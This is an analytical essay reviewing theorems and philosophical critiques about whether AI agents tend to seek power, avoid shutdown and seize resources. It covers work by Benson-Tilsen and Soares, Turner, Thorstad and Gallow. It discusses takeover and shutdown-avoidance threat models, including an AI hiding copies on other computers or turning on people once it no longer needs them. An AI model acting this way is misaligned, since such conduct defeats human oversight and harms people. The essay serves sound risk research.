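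When extra paperclips stop counting, the two plans tie, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't specify how their agent breaks ties. If the trips had any downside, however small, leaving the valley alone would be the only optimal plan. A little uncertainty could instead favor making the trips. If there were a 1% chance that the factory would waste 10 units of energy, ten spare units would save 0.1 paperclips on average, so a trip would be worth making if it lost fewer than 0.1 paperclips. The model has no chance events, so it leaves out this reason for taking more than the goal requires.

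### When the AI does care about the region

Early in their paper, Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they will argue that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". Their general theorem supports a much weaker claim, because a single withdrawal from H satisfies it. They get near-total stripping of H only in a more specific example called the Bit Universe.

Each region of the Bit Universe has the same number of bits, m, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose region H has a weight of zero, the other regions have positive weights and contain at least m zeros between them, and the AI starts with no stored energy. Every optimal plan then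 burns all the bits in H, or all but one, because the AI could always use two remaining bits to get one more 1 in a region it cares about.

Giving H a positive weight doesn't necessarily help the people who live there. The AI then turns the bits in H into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0, regardless of the arrangement the residents prefer. The paper concludes that the AI doesn't leave H alone, whatever the AI values. But there is an exception if H has the highest weight and is already how the AI wants it, with every bit a 1. Burning any of those bits would lose more than the energy could gain elsewhere, so the AI never touches H.

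The usual paperclip maximiser, which wants paperclips anywhere in the universe, is not indifferent to the valley, because it would like the valley to be full of paperclips. If it turned the valley into paperclips on the spot and gained no new resources, all its actions there would be null. The theorem about taking resources wouldn't cover this case, but the people in the valley would be no better off.

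In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, presumably from the AI's designers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low weight for the human region, and Thorstad thinks designers could easily make it high. The AI would then move resources into that region from the others. I think he is right that the low weight needs an argument. But a high weight protects people only if the AI also values the right things about their region. In the Bit Universe, a high weight on 1s doesn't help residents who want a mixture of 0s and 1s. Thorstad also points out that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems don't support their assumption that an AI's preferences would be independent of human ones.

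### How many AIs would be indifferent

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes it as being about strategies that tend to be useful for "most possible ends", but Benson-Tilsen and Soares work out the best plan for one AI with one utility function. They don't count ends or assign a probability to any utility function, so their theorem would hold whether one AI in a million or nearly all AIs were indifferent to people. It supports the counting argument's usefulness and pursuit premises for indifferent AIs, but not its weighting premise. Later theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues do compare numbers of goals.

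Thorstad therefore finds the result plausible but not very informative. He writes that we already knew an AI that cared nothing for humanity wouldn't treat it well, just as he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. That is a little harsh, because Tipler's claim was about indifferent AIs too, and the model shows that to defend it, Tipler would also have to show either that the AI would lose more than it gained by taking the resources in the human region, or that it has no use for them.

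Exact indifference is also a very special case, because the AI has to assign exactly the same number to every possible state of H. If H had a thousand possible states and we drew their numbers independently from any continuous range, the probability that they were all identical would be zero. The version of the theorem for AIs that care a little is more useful, because it replaces exact indifference with a threshold. But we would need to know how often an AI's stake in the human region is smaller than what it could gain elsewhere with that region's resources, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't estimate.

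### What additive utility rules out

Because the AI's utility is a sum over regions, the value it gives to paperclips in the factory can't depend on what happened in the valley. The model therefore can't represent an AI that values each paperclip at 1 if the valley is intact and at 0 if the valley is ruined. It can include a fixed penalty for ruining the valley, but that protects the valley only if the penalty is larger than anything the AI could gain by ruining it.

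Only the final state counts, so the AI also can't care how that state came about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that agents will trade and cooperate only while that gains them more than taking resources by force. If the people in the valley would sell the AI 80 units of energy over the years, and it could seize only 60 by attacking now, it would trade. But near the end it would have a reason to seize whatever was left, if it could still turn it into paperclips in time. An AI that cared about keeping its agreements might not do this, but the model can't represent such an AI unless broken agreements change the final state of a region.

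Thorstad lists several ways philosophers have tried to block such objectionable trade-offs, including moral constraints, risk aversion and limits on utility. Moral constraints would protect the valley. I doubt that the other two would do much to protect it if the AI were fully indifferent to it. The model contains no risk, so risk aversion wouldn't change the AI's choice. A limit on total utility doesn't change the optimal plan either, as long as the AI still prefers 160 paperclips to 100. A limit can help when the AI already values the valley a little. If an untouched valley is worth 40 and paperclips beyond 130 add no value, the AI would gain at most 30 by taking the energy and lose 40, so it leaves the valley alone.

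Thorstad also suggests having the AI estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, then multiply the act's utility by that probability. If the probability were 10% for emptying the valley and 100% for leaving it, emptying it would score 16 and leaving it 100, so the AI would stay at home. The model leaves out training, so it doesn't show whether developers could reliably give an AI this rule.

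### What perfect planning leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that resources can only give an agent more freedom of action, so having more is never a disadvantage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out when this holds. If an AI gains new options and keeps all its old ones, with their value unchanged and no added drawbacks, its best option can't get worse. Acquiring resources in the real world takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response. The model can include some of these drawbacks within a region, but regions affect each other only through the AI's resources, so people in the valley can't march on the factory. Tarsney argues that the model gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations, partly because of its regions and resource rules.

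The authors accept that assuming perfect maximisation is close to assuming omniscience, and that their model can't show when a more limited system would start to behave this way. But they argue that a powerful system that only approximates maximisation would probably strip the same regions if it could figure out how. That seems reasonable when the gain is large and obvious, but less convincing when the gain depends on a long chain of consequences that the system might get wrong.

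The agent in the model knows everything, has no body and owns resources that never decay. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about ''formalizing instrumental goals*, accepts that each simplification might be harmless by itself, but thinks that together they hide the main danger to a real AI, which is breaking down. A real AI would need power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. Neyer, who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, says it is very hard to get a robot to reliably re-seat an optical cable. The AI also might not know exactly which parts of the world it depended on, so it could destroy itself by stripping the wrong region. Its safest strategy might then be to look after the people around it.

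In our example, suppose the people in the valley also repair the factory, and without them it would break down after making 20 paperclips. The AI would then leave their energy alone, even though it was indifferent to them. But the AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying to Neyer, pointed out that this is a reason not to kill people suddenly, and doesn't stop an AI from gradually automating their work. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, expected an AI to build self-replicating robots somewhere remote first, and to turn on people once it no longer needed them. Neyer accepted Ngo's point and asked what a gradual replacement would look like. Sparing people can therefore be optimal while an AI depends on them, but an AI that wants more paperclips has a reason to end that dependence.

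## Counting reward functions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares fixed an AI's goal and worked out its best plan. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead fixed the environment and compared the goals an agent could have in it. They proved that in many environments, including many where people can switch the agent off, keeping options open is optimal for most of those goals. Several later theorems build on this result, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) presents it as a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis.

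### States, policies and power

The agent is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it picks an action, and the current state and action alone determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. Researchers call a world like this a Markov decision process, or MDP.

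Later rewards can count for less than earlier ones. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ, the discount rate, is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step away and about 0.05 fifty steps away. If γ is 1, only the agent's average reward in the very long run counts, so the states it merely passes through make no difference. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on total discounted reward, or on average reward if γ is 1.

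Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function and V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R would collect, starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and gets that reward whatever it does. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

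Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that one state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. If the agent can move straight to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n such states, its power is n/(n + 1).

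Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent can have a lot of it without controlling anybody. How much power an agent has in a given state also depends on which reward functions we average over. If we were certain that an agent wanted only to be in the shutdown state, it would have the greatest possible power in that state. Tarsney likewise concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

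### What "most" means

To avoid choosing one set of probabilities, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its own rearrangements, made by assigning the same rewards to the states in every possible way. If three states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to do this. They call the full set an orbit.

In this terminology, most reward functions favour option A over option B if every orbit contains at least as many reward functions that favour A as favour B. Reward functions that make A and B equally good count for neither side. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half of the cases that aren't ties.

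This claim is about numbers of reward functions, and it becomes a claim about probability only with an added assumption. The usual one is that rewards are exchangeable, which means that swapping the rewards of any two states doesn't change a reward function's probability. Turner and colleagues mention in a footnote that their use of "most" weights every member of an orbit equally, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

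### Four final states

Suppose an agent with γ = 1 will end up permanently in one of four states: running a factory, running a laboratory, tending a garden or being shut down. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of them. The same is true of any four different numbers. So if rewards are exchangeable and we ignore ties, the probability that shutdown is best is 25%.

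With more final states to choose from, the share falls.

| Final states other than shutdown | Share of reward functions that make shutdown best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999,999 | 0.0001% |

The count treats shutdown like any other final state. The factory is also best in a quarter of cases, and shutdown beats it half the time. Like any single final state, shutdown is best less often than the other three combined. Shutdown is different because the agent can never leave it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room. Most reward functions don't make it best to stand in the exact centre forever, but the robot may still cross the centre on its way somewhere else. An agent can't pass through shutdown, so to end up anywhere else, it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

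The result also depends on the agent's patience. Suppose the factory, the laboratory and the garden all lie at the end of a corridor. If γ is 0, the agent looks only one step ahead, so it compares shutdown with the corridor and prefers shutdown for half of the reward functions. The 25% figure applies to an agent that ignores the corridor and considers only where it will end up.

An agent might be equally happy with two of the four final states and have no use for the other two. Shutdown is then one of its two favourites in half of the rearrangements, but never its only favourite. The definition of "most" ignores these ties, so it also leaves out the half of these agents that would have no objection to shutdown.

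### The two theorems

The general theorems also account for the states the agent visits along the way. For each policy, Turner and colleagues list how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. Let F(s) be the set of all lists available from state s. They say that F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every list in F(s′) into a list in F(s). For example, the set for a room where the agent can settle in either of two corners contains a copy of the set for a room where it can settle in only one.

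**More options tend to mean more power.** Whenever F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), the following is true at every discount rate:

POWER(s, γ) ≥(most) POWER(s′, γ)

**Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Let a and a′ be two actions available in state s, and let F(s, a) be the set of lists for policies that take a there. Suppose F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′), and that the agent can reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them. Then for every discount rate:

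P(a is optimal in s) ≥(most) P(a′ is optimal in s)

Both proofs rely on swapping rewards. Whenever a reward function makes the smaller set of options better, swapping the rewards of each matched pair of states makes the larger set better. This swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so every orbit has at least as many reward functions that favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

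The matching has to be exact, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments meet the conditions for every discount rate. Their result about shutdown comes from a theorem with weaker conditions, which applies when the discount rate γ is 1. It implies that if there are at least two states in which an agent could stay forever, then for each of them, most reward functions make it at least as good to end up somewhere else.

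Optimal policies don't always seek power, even when power is defined as the ability to achieve goals. In one small environment in the paper's appendix, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. Yet north is the best choice with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions. Power is an average over goals, so one state can have more power than another by being much better for a few goals, even if it is slightly worse for most.

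### Other decision-makers and trained agents

Real systems rarely find the optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a particular rearrangement of its settings turns any settings that lead to the first set into settings that lead to the second. If n different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

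Their simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three possible endings: the player dies to a ghost, gets a cherry or gets an apple. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six possible orders and a piece of fruit is best in the other four. The player doesn't have to be optimal, since one who picks an ending at random also survives two times out of three. The condition does rule out a player who always chooses the ghost, whatever the settings.

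Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be easier to retarget. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items couldn't send it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores more thoroughly could learn to go wherever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently capable training methods would, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world.

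Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, took training into account more directly. They considered only the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent learns one of these. Under further simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. Considering only these goals removes many others from the count, but "likely" still requires a way of weighting those that remain.

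### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad objects that these theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the premise that many agents would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. A theorem about shutdown might explain why people would fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. But they write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking policies would disempower others.

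One way to fill the gap is to argue that keeping options open requires resources. An agent with more matter and energy can do more things. But people and what they have built may also give an agent options. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Under most reward functions, it is best for the robot not to break the vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer possibilities. Gallow similarly argues that an AI that removed people would have fewer agents to interact with.

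Another argument is that the agents in these theorems seek power, and that an AI that seeks power is dangerous. Thorstad replies that power here only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An AI that wanted to save the whales would also avoid shutdown, because it couldn't save them while switched off. Turner and Tadepalli accept that we sometimes want an agent to resist deactivation, and give the example of a robotic mapmaker that protects itself. The count of goals that favour avoiding shutdown therefore includes goals that are good for people.

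The most promising way to connect avoiding shutdown with disempowering humanity is to argue that an AI might have to do so to make sure nobody could switch it off. Thorstad grants that this argument would work if agents saw disempowerment as necessary. But an AI might have easier ways to protect itself, such as hiding copies on other computers or becoming too useful to turn off. Which approach would work best depends on the AI's abilities and on how people would respond, and the theorems don't cover either.

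Even when more options are better for an agent, its motive to get them can be very weak. Suppose rewards are again independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and an agent can already choose among 99 final states. Its best one is worth 0.99 on average. If it could seize control of something that gave it 900 more, the average would rise to 0.999. But if a failed attempt meant shutdown, worth 0.5 on average, trying would lower the average result whenever the chance of failure was above about 1.8%. Particular agents could still have much more to gain, and goals like "as many paperclips as possible" don't level off in this way.

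We could try to apply the count directly to resources. Suppose there are 1,000 possible final states, and an agent could reach 50 of them while leaving nearly everything alone. If rewards are exchangeable, there is a 5% chance that the agent would prefer one of those 50. But we would need to justify both the 50 and the 1,000.

### Dreamland

Thorstad shows how much depends on those numbers. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless inside its own computer, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The second theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is best under most reward functions.

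In the example with four final states, we could replace shutdown with 97 states in which the agent sits in a sealed computer with its counter stopped at a different number of sheep. One of these harmless states would then be best 97% of the time, although the factory, the laboratory and the garden are as attractive as before. Dividing those three states as well, for example by the colour of the factory's walls or the arrangement of the flower beds, could restore the original conclusion.

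| How we describe the final states | Harmless | Others | Share of reward functions that make a harmless state best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is a single state | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Shutdown becomes 97 sheep-counting states | 97 | 3 | 97% |
| Each of the others also becomes 1,000 states | 97 | 3,000 | 3% |

Equal weighting had the same problem with Keynes's book and Norton's board of squares. Describing harmless outcomes in more detail increases their number, and enough detail reverses the result.

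Thorstad thinks Dreamland leaves defenders with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would go there, but then developers could easily avert the danger by teaching their AIs about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. They may well be right, but they are then no longer relying on the number of states, and a critic could ask why the states outside Dreamland should count separately.

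The second choice is much more plausible. With exchangeable rewards, knowing how much an agent values counting 12 sheep is no more help in predicting how much it values counting 13 than in predicting how much it values running a factory. Suppose instead that all 97 harmless states share one random reward between 0 and 1, and each has its own small bonus of up to 0.01. The other three states have independent rewards between 0 and 1, as before. A harmless state is now best about 26% of the time, barely more than when shutdown was a single state. Adding more states makes a large difference only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them. So to predict what an AI will do, we need to know how many distinctions its goal makes, and we can't learn that from a map of its environment.

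### Who decides what counts as a state

Turner had answered a version of this objection years earlier, in the 2021 blog post *MDPs are not subjective*. He had once thought the theorems depended on subjective choices about how to describe an environment, but he later decided this was a mistake. When developers build an agent, they decide what information it receives and which actions it can take. These decisions, together with how the environment behaves, fix the number of states.

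Turner again uses Pac-Man as his example. When the red ghost kills Pac-Man, the agent gets one "game over" screen. Turner says that counting this death as 5 googolplex different states would be a false factual claim about what the agent receives as input. (A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros.) He accepts that if the agent could tell apart 5 googolplex versions of that screen, and could have different rewards for each, most optimal policies would make Pac-Man die at once.

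This is a good answer to critics who only rename things. It also means that Turner accepts the conclusion about Dreamland if somebody builds it and gives the agent a way to distinguish its states. Whether most goals favour avoiding shutdown would then depend on a design choice with no obvious connection to danger.

A reader of another version of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, objected that the subjective choice simply moves to the choice of what the agent observes. Turner replied that this is an empirical question about the agents people will build, and that we can consider each likely design in turn. He thought it plausible that the designs wouldn't differ much in practice, but he didn't claim to have shown it.

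Another reader, who posts as ofer, brought up a chatbot that sells things. If its state is all the text written so far, every message leads to a different state and leaves the same number of possible continuations. Turner agreed that most goals over such states wouldn't favour any particular kind of message. Ofer was thinking of a chatbot whose goal was to get customers' money, and which could get more of it by hacking computers and preventing anyone from interfering. Turner answered that this was one particular goal, and the theorems are about most goals. That is correct, but it means an agent with the wrong goal could still be dangerous in an environment where the theorems predict nothing.

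A defender could avoid the choice of design by counting every physical arrangement as a state. Using more resources then opens up vastly more final states than a Dreamland inside one computer can. For example, an AI might write a 100-character note, using 26 letters and a space, before it switches itself off. It could write about 10^143 physically different notes, so there are at least that many harmless outcomes. But a whole planet's matter could be arranged in so many more ways that the notes would make up almost none of the total.

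This is probably the best reply available, but it requires very strange goals. Exchangeable rewards would nearly always give each arrangement its own number, unrelated to the numbers for similar arrangements. Just 300 switches, each on or off, have about 2 × 10^90 arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no AI could store a separate reward for each. Any goal that an AI could actually have must value arrangements according to some rule, and most rules ignore most of the differences between arrangements. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would still use the whole planet, but because of its particular rule. The rule "keep this one room tidy" applies to just as many arrangements and ignores nearly all the differences outside the room.

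### Values the agent could have had

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about what it will do by rearranging them. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and its best alternative a value of 2. It will choose shutdown, even though it would avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of its values.

Those rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, for example after slightly different training. Thorstad doubts that it could, and uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who enjoys robbery and hates helping, but a slightly different upbringing wouldn't plausibly have made him that person. If he also values blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange the four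 numbers make a crime his favourite option. This is the same three-quarters as in the example with four final states, but it is almost no evidence of how likely he is to commit a crime.

The comparison favors AI a little, because we know much more about how people come to have ordinary moral values than about how an AI would. Someone who knew nothing about Thorstad's background might reasonably be less confident, but swapping his values at random would still be a poor model of what could have gone wrong. Turner and colleagues think that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking. They similarly concede that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that one without dangerous incentives may be hard to specify.

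Known mistakes in training look different from random swaps. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the top of the red block, so it turned the block on its end and let it fall. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Both goals were closely related to what had earned rewards in training. A random rearrangement would have been just as likely to make the second system value standing in a particular corner as collecting keys.

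A goal can be close to the intended one and still have terrible results, so these examples don't show that mistakes in more powerful systems would be harmless. Thorstad argues that more capable systems would understand instructions too well to make such crude errors. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood what people want, but much weaker evidence about how it would act with real power, because a system could understand human values and still have other goals.

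Turner later described his two papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments. He said he had misdirected thousands of hours to such theorems because he had believed that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. The proofs are still valid, but he rejects the step from a claim about "most reward functions" to a prediction about trained AI systems.

Turner's reason is that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, whereas in training, developers use rewards to adjust a neural network's internal numbers, and the resulting system may not pursue the reward or anything like it. Turner and Tadepalli had already warned about this in a footnote to their paper. Turner now thinks that a sound argument would have to estimate how many settings of a network's internal numbers produce each kind of behaviour, which is much harder than counting goals,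 and he doubts that anyone understands neural networks well enough to do it. He still worries about the risks of people deliberately turning AI systems into autonomous agents and giving them large projects.

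## Drawing an AI's desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow sets aside doubts like Turner's about how AIs get their goals. He grants the counting argument's weighting premise, that we should treat a superintelligent AI's desires as a random draw from all possible desires unless somebody designs them carefully. He then asks what such an AI, which he calls Sia, would choose if it were fully rational. He finds that random desires make some kinds of choice more likely than others, but don't produce a general tendency to acquire resources or to stay alive.

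Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes between resources being useful to an AI and the AI pursuing them, and he tests only whether pursuing them would be rational for Sia. Some people have told him that the drawbacks of getting resources would be so small for a superintelligence that it would pursue them anyway. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that Sia's drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about its desires. That answer is good for drawbacks such as lost time but weaker for the risk of failure, because a more capable AI would fail less often whatever it wanted.

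### Desires about whole worlds

A "world" in Gallow's model is a complete history of everything, and Sia's desires give each world a number. Sia can therefore care about worlds in which it no longer exists, just as people can care about what happens after they die. Gallow requires three things of our probabilities for these numbers:

- We expect Sia to want every world to the same degree, which he calls μ.
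- Sia is as likely to want a world by a given amount more than μ as by the same amount less.
- The numbers are independent, so learning how much Sia wants some worlds tells us nothing about how much it wants the others.

He tries to prove things that are true of any decision Sia might face, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those decisions.

Some of the results depend on how much detail a world includes. In a "small world" decision, two different acts can lead to the same world, so Sia can't care which it performed. In a "grand world" decision, each world includes the act that led to it, so no two acts lead to the same world, and Sia can want or not want an act for its own sake.

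Suppose Sia can take any one of three prizes or spin a wheel that awards one of them at random. In the small-world version, spinning the wheel is never the only best choice, because the average value of the three prizes can't be higher than the value of the best one. In the grand-world version, winning a prize on the wheel and taking it directly are different worlds, so Sia could prefer to spin if it likes surprises. Gallow proves that for every act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires make that act the best one.

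He thinks real decisions are grand-world decisions. He says that if Sia most wants to calculate digits of pi, we shouldn't assume it would be willing to interrupt its calculations to use humanity's atoms. Whether an AI would have strong desires about its own acts is a separate question, and the answer matters a great deal.

### A single choice

Gallow's simplest result is that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A. The difference between the expected utilities of A and B is a weighted sum of how much Sia wants each world. How much Sia wants a given world is as likely to be above μ as below it by the same amount, and μ cancels out, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. This is also true of small-world decisions, so if Sia has to choose between seizing a planet and watering a plant, the probability that it seizes the planet is 50%.

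When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, some can be more likely choices than others. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages of independent numbers tend to fall near the middle of the range. The average of ten dice is rarely close to 1 or 6, while a single die often lands on one of them. So an act with many possible results will probably have a middling expected utility, and an act with a predictable result is more likely to have a very high or very low one. A very high expected utility leads Sia to choose the act, while a very low one makes little difference because Sia can choose something else.

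To make this precise, Gallow adds the assumption that Sia's desires for all worlds follow the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ. If P(W) is the probability that an act leads to world W, then:

standard deviation of the act's expected utility = σ × √(sum of P(W)² over all worlds)

The square root is 1 for an act whose result is certain, and it gets smaller as the probability spreads over more worlds. In a grand-world decision, an act with a larger standard deviation has a better chance of being the best. Gallow illustrates this with three acts whose bell curves have different widths, and their chances of being the best are 38%, 33% and 29%. Acts with one, two and four equally likely results give the same percentages.

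| Equally likely results of the act | Standard deviation of its expected utility | Chance that it is the best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 38% |
| 2 | 0.71σ | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50σ | 29% |

Gallow also proves that in a grand-world decision with n acts, each act has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen. This minimum is 25% with three acts, 12.5% with four, and about 0.2% with ten. An act has an even chance of beating any one rival. If it has beaten one, it is probably fairly good by Sia's standards, so its chance of beating the next is at least even too.

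In a single decision of this kind, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. An act has to beat every rival to be the best, so no act has more than a 50% chance of being Sia's choice.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because several acts can have the same effect on people. If Sia has nine ways to take the resources and one way to leave them, and all ten are equally predictable, it has a 90% chance of taking them. As with Keynes's book, the probability depends on how we divide the possibilities.

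### Choices that lead to more choices

An AI would usually take resources to use them later, so looking at a single choice leaves out most of the reason to take them. Gallow therefore also considers sequences of choices, under two theories of how a rational agent makes them. A "resolute" agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it would later prefer something else. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will choose at each later stage and picks its first step accordingly. An agent that can bind itself to a plan in advance behaves like a resolute one.

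Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day for five days. It can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. Under Gallow's assumptions, a resolute Sia is equally likely to choose any of the five plans, and four of them start with waiting, so it waits on the first day 80% of the time. A sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the other four, and also waits 80% of the time. With 100 prizes, both wait 99% of the time. Gallow concludes that, other things being equal, a Sia with random desires is more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later.

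The same reasoning gives Sia some tendency to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will certainly pick the first prize. Keeping them gives it the better of two worlds, and changing them gives it one other world. With equal spreads, keeping them is best two times out of three. This is the only instrumental goal on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds some support for, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes it.

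Gallow denies that a tendency towards more choices is the same as a tendency towards survival and resources, even though a dead agent can't make choices and an agent with few resources has fewer options. He imagines a game of Russian roulette in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. An agent equally likely to adopt any of the eleven would play the first round 91% of the time and survive the whole game only about 47% of the time.

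The example proves that liking choices is different from wanting to survive, but it depends on the safe option leading to no further choices. In real life, an agent that declined to play would still be alive the next day, with far more choices ahead of it than ten rounds of roulette offer. Gallow accepts that the two tendencies may overlap in particular decisions, and they probably do in most ordinary ones.

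He also denies that a preference for predictable acts would make Sia more likely to take resources or remove people. Sia can't know what it would do after improving its intelligence, so self-improvement might leave more to chance. A world without people might be easier to predict, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back. Keeping a strange and disruptive agent alive could leave more to chance than ending its life.

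Finally, Gallow uses "bias" in a weak sense: an act only has to be more likely than it would be if every act had the same chance. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, that would not make extermination the default outcome.

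### Whether similar worlds have similar value

Gallow posted a draft of the paper online in June 2023, and a reader objected that it compared the wrong things. The reader suggested a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an AI can edit over a million time steps. The AI could make small edits throughout, or spend the first step on better technology and make larger edits after that. Gallow proved that any one plan that starts with technology has an even chance of beating any one plan that doesn't. But nearly all of the best plans could still start with technology, as instrumental convergence predicts.

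Gallow replied that two tendencies conflict in a case like this. There may be more plans that start by gaining power, which makes that first step more likely, but those plans leave more to chance, which makes each of them less likely. He had no idea which tendency would be stronger in the reader's example.

In a simpler case, leaving the resources leads to one predictable world, while taking them lets Sia choose among three options. If each option is as predictable as leaving, Sia takes the resources 75% of the time. If each has four equally likely results, it still takes them 65% of the time. Unpredictability can't bring the figure below 50%, because Sia leaves the resources only if it prefers leaving to all three options, and it has only an even chance of preferring leaving to any one of them. The answer is less clear if leaving also allows choices later.

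In the reader's example, the two sides disagree mainly because of Gallow's independence condition. Suppose an AI chooses a step size of one unit or ten, then moves a marker three steps along a line, each to the left or right. Small steps can take the marker to −3, −1, 1 or 3, and large steps can take it to −30, −10, 10 or 30. If the value of each position is an independent draw, the eight positions are equally likely to be the best, so the AI chooses large steps half the time, even though they can take the marker ten times as far. If the AI instead wants the marker as far as possible in one direction, it always chooses large steps.

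Most goals we can describe assign similar values to similar worlds, and another reader criticised the independence condition for this reason. But such goals don't always favour greater power. If the AI wants the marker as close as possible to a target, and the target is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 40, it chooses large steps 84% of the time. If the range is −10 to 10, it chooses them 35% of the time. So we also need to know how much of the world an AI would have to change to get what it wants.

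Gallow agreed that his choice of probabilities was the natural thing to object to. He said he had picked the most natural distribution he could think of, to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis, and he asked what critics would use instead. That is a fair question for anyone who makes claims about "most goals" without saying how to weight them.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

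Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that most goals favour power, and he tries to state it in a more general form than the earlier theorems. His agents face a sequence of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. They maximise expected utility and pick at random when options tie. Besides the two conditions on random utility functions above, he assumes that an agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes, because a completely indifferent system would have no goals.

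Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. But swapping those utilities can't change the probabilities, so his agents, like those with exchangeable rewards, can't treat two kinds of forest as more alike than a forest and a car park. The objection about similar worlds therefore applies to his model too.

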